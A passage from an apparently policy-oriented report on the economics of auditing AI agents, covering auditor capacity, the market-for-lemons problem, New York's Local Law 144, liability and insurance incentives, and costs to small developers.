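The audit workload depends most on the number of agents, which is partly a matter of what counts as one agent. If 20 banks buy the same refund agent and set their own limits and policies, a certifier could treat it as one product or as 20 agents. The next biggest factor is retesting, since an agent that changes every week needs far more work than one that changes every two months.

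Three measures could reduce the total. Evaluators could share test environments, such as a simulated bank with ready-made customers and transactions, and would then need to write perhaps a third as many new scenarios. Automated attackers and LLM judges might halve the time spent on attacks and grading. Evaluators could also reuse a supplier's evidence. If the 10,000 agents were 500 products with 20 customers each, an outside evaluator would test each product fully, and each customer's setup would need only about 30 days of local testing a year.

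| Measure | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| Automated testing | 9,600 |
| Shared test environments | 8,200 |
| Automated testing and shared environments | 5,900 |
| Reusable supplier evidence | 2,100 |
| All three | 1,800 |

Reusing evidence saves far more than the other two measures together. Even with all three, the 1,260 auditors would be too few. At the lower growth rate, there would be enough in about two years if the number of agents stayed the same. About 84% of the remaining work would be local testing. If banks and hospitals gave that work to their own validators, it would still cost money, but outside evaluators would need fewer than 300 people.

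Each saving carries a risk. Vendors may tune their agents to a shared environment, and one wrong answer key could distort hundreds of certificates. Automated testers can miss the same faults that the agent misses. If an evaluator overlooks a fault in a product, all 20 customers will have it. Some of the time saved should therefore go into checking the shared tests and repeating a sample of the product audits.

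### Who would pay for a careful audit?

More auditors won't help if nobody pays them to be careful. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained the problem using the example of second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling them.

Careful auditors can be driven out of the market if clients can't tell them from careless ones. In a hypothetical case, a careful audit takes 120 days at £800 a day, so it costs £96,000, and it saves a bank £120,000 in losses. A careless audit costs £10,000 and saves £20,000. If half of all auditors are careful and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most £70,000, the average of the two savings. A careful auditor would lose £26,000 at that price and leave the market. The bank would then expect a careless audit and pay at most £20,000, even though both sides would have gained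 from a careful audit priced between £96,000 and £120,000.

Frontier Economics lists this information gap as one of four barriers in the British market, along with positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. The externality arises because an audit also protects customers who don't pay for it, so the bank has too little reason to buy one.

Many buyers also don't know what to ask for. In a DSIT-commissioned survey of 1,347 British business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most users seek assurance to protect their reputation, and a cheap certificate can protect it almost as well as a thorough one until something goes wrong. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed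 that AI tools already need certification before they reach the market. People who believe this have little reason to ask for a certificate.

Demand may still be growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors now want evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures for how common these demands are, and its members include companies that sell assurance. DSIT's estimate of how much more buyers might spend ranges from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, so the size of the unmet demand is uncertain.

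### New York's audit law

A legal duty to get audits creates demand for them directly, but only if somebody enforces it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required many employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law. Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, since rejected applicants could use the figures in court.

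Enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even if everyone complied with the law, applicants would learn little about whether a tool works. The law requires an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group but would be useless. Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed criticised the law for such limits, though some thought it had at least made audits more normal.

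Large buyers can avoid part of the enforcement problem by refusing to pay without a test report, but they still need someone who can judge whether the report is any good.

### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to look for an audit that finds faults. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised product liability law that expressly covers software. The law covers injury and death, which could matter if an agent wrongly renews a blood thinner prescription, but it would do little for a customer wrongly refused a €40 refund because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

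Governments can also reward audited companies with protection from lawsuits. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, by Armilla, a company that arranges AI insurance, describes a proposal in California's SB 813 to exempt developers from certain lawsuits if an independent panel had approved their models. This would make certificates very valuable, but a lenient auditor's certificate would be just as valuable as a strict one's. Injured people could also lose their claim for compensation because an auditor had missed something. It would be safer to let a company use a good audit as evidence that it took care, while still allowing a court to examine the audit.

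Insurance can create demand for audits without a new law. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company whose general policy contains such an exclusion must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover.

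Some insurers now cover losses caused by AI tools. In 2025 Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. It might pay out, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85% and the drop caused a loss. In early 2026 ElevenLabs obtained insurance linked to its AIUC-1 certificate. An insurer that covers drops in performance needs a reliable initial measurement, so it has its own reason to care about the quality of the test.

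A discount on one customer's premium may not cover the cost of a careful audit. Suppose an insurer expects claims of £40,000 a year from one bank's refund agent, and a careful audit would halve them. The insurer can then take at most about £20,000 off the premium, far less than the audit's £96,000 cost. If 20 banks use the same product and the audit halves the claims from all of them, the total possible discount rises to £400,000. Insurance therefore creates much stronger demand for audits when many customers can rely on the same evidence.

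Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate how much an audit reduces losses. Until they have more, they may base premiums on whether a company holds a certificate, which again rewards companies for buying the cheapest one.

### The cost to small developers

An audit costs about the same for a small vendor as for a large one. The 240 days of work a year in the capacity estimate cost £192,000 at £800 a day. Shared environments and automated testing would cut this to about £94,000. A vendor with 20 customers could recover that by charging each of them £4,700, but a start-up with two would have to charge each £47,000.

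The roadmap describes a similar problem in cybersecurity. Certifying a product under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. In medical devices, about 90% of notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized companies, which is more encouraging, but that figure excludes companies that gave up or never applied.

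Exempting small vendors would be risky, because an agent from a company with five employees can harm as many patients as one from a large company. The AI Act instead requires lower conformity assessment fees for smaller providers, in proportion to their size. Unless someone covers the rest of the auditor's costs, auditors will prefer large clients. Public money might go further if it paid for shared test environments where small vendors could find faults before an audit.

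A certifier can also match the depth of the audit to the harm an agent can do. A start-up whose refund agent can pay at most €20 per purchase might begin with 300 scenarios instead of 3,000, cutting the writing time from 65 days to about seven. If the agent passed them all, the certifier could certify a failure rate of at most 1%, rather than 0.1%. The start-up could pay for the larger test once it had enough customers to justify a higher refund limit.
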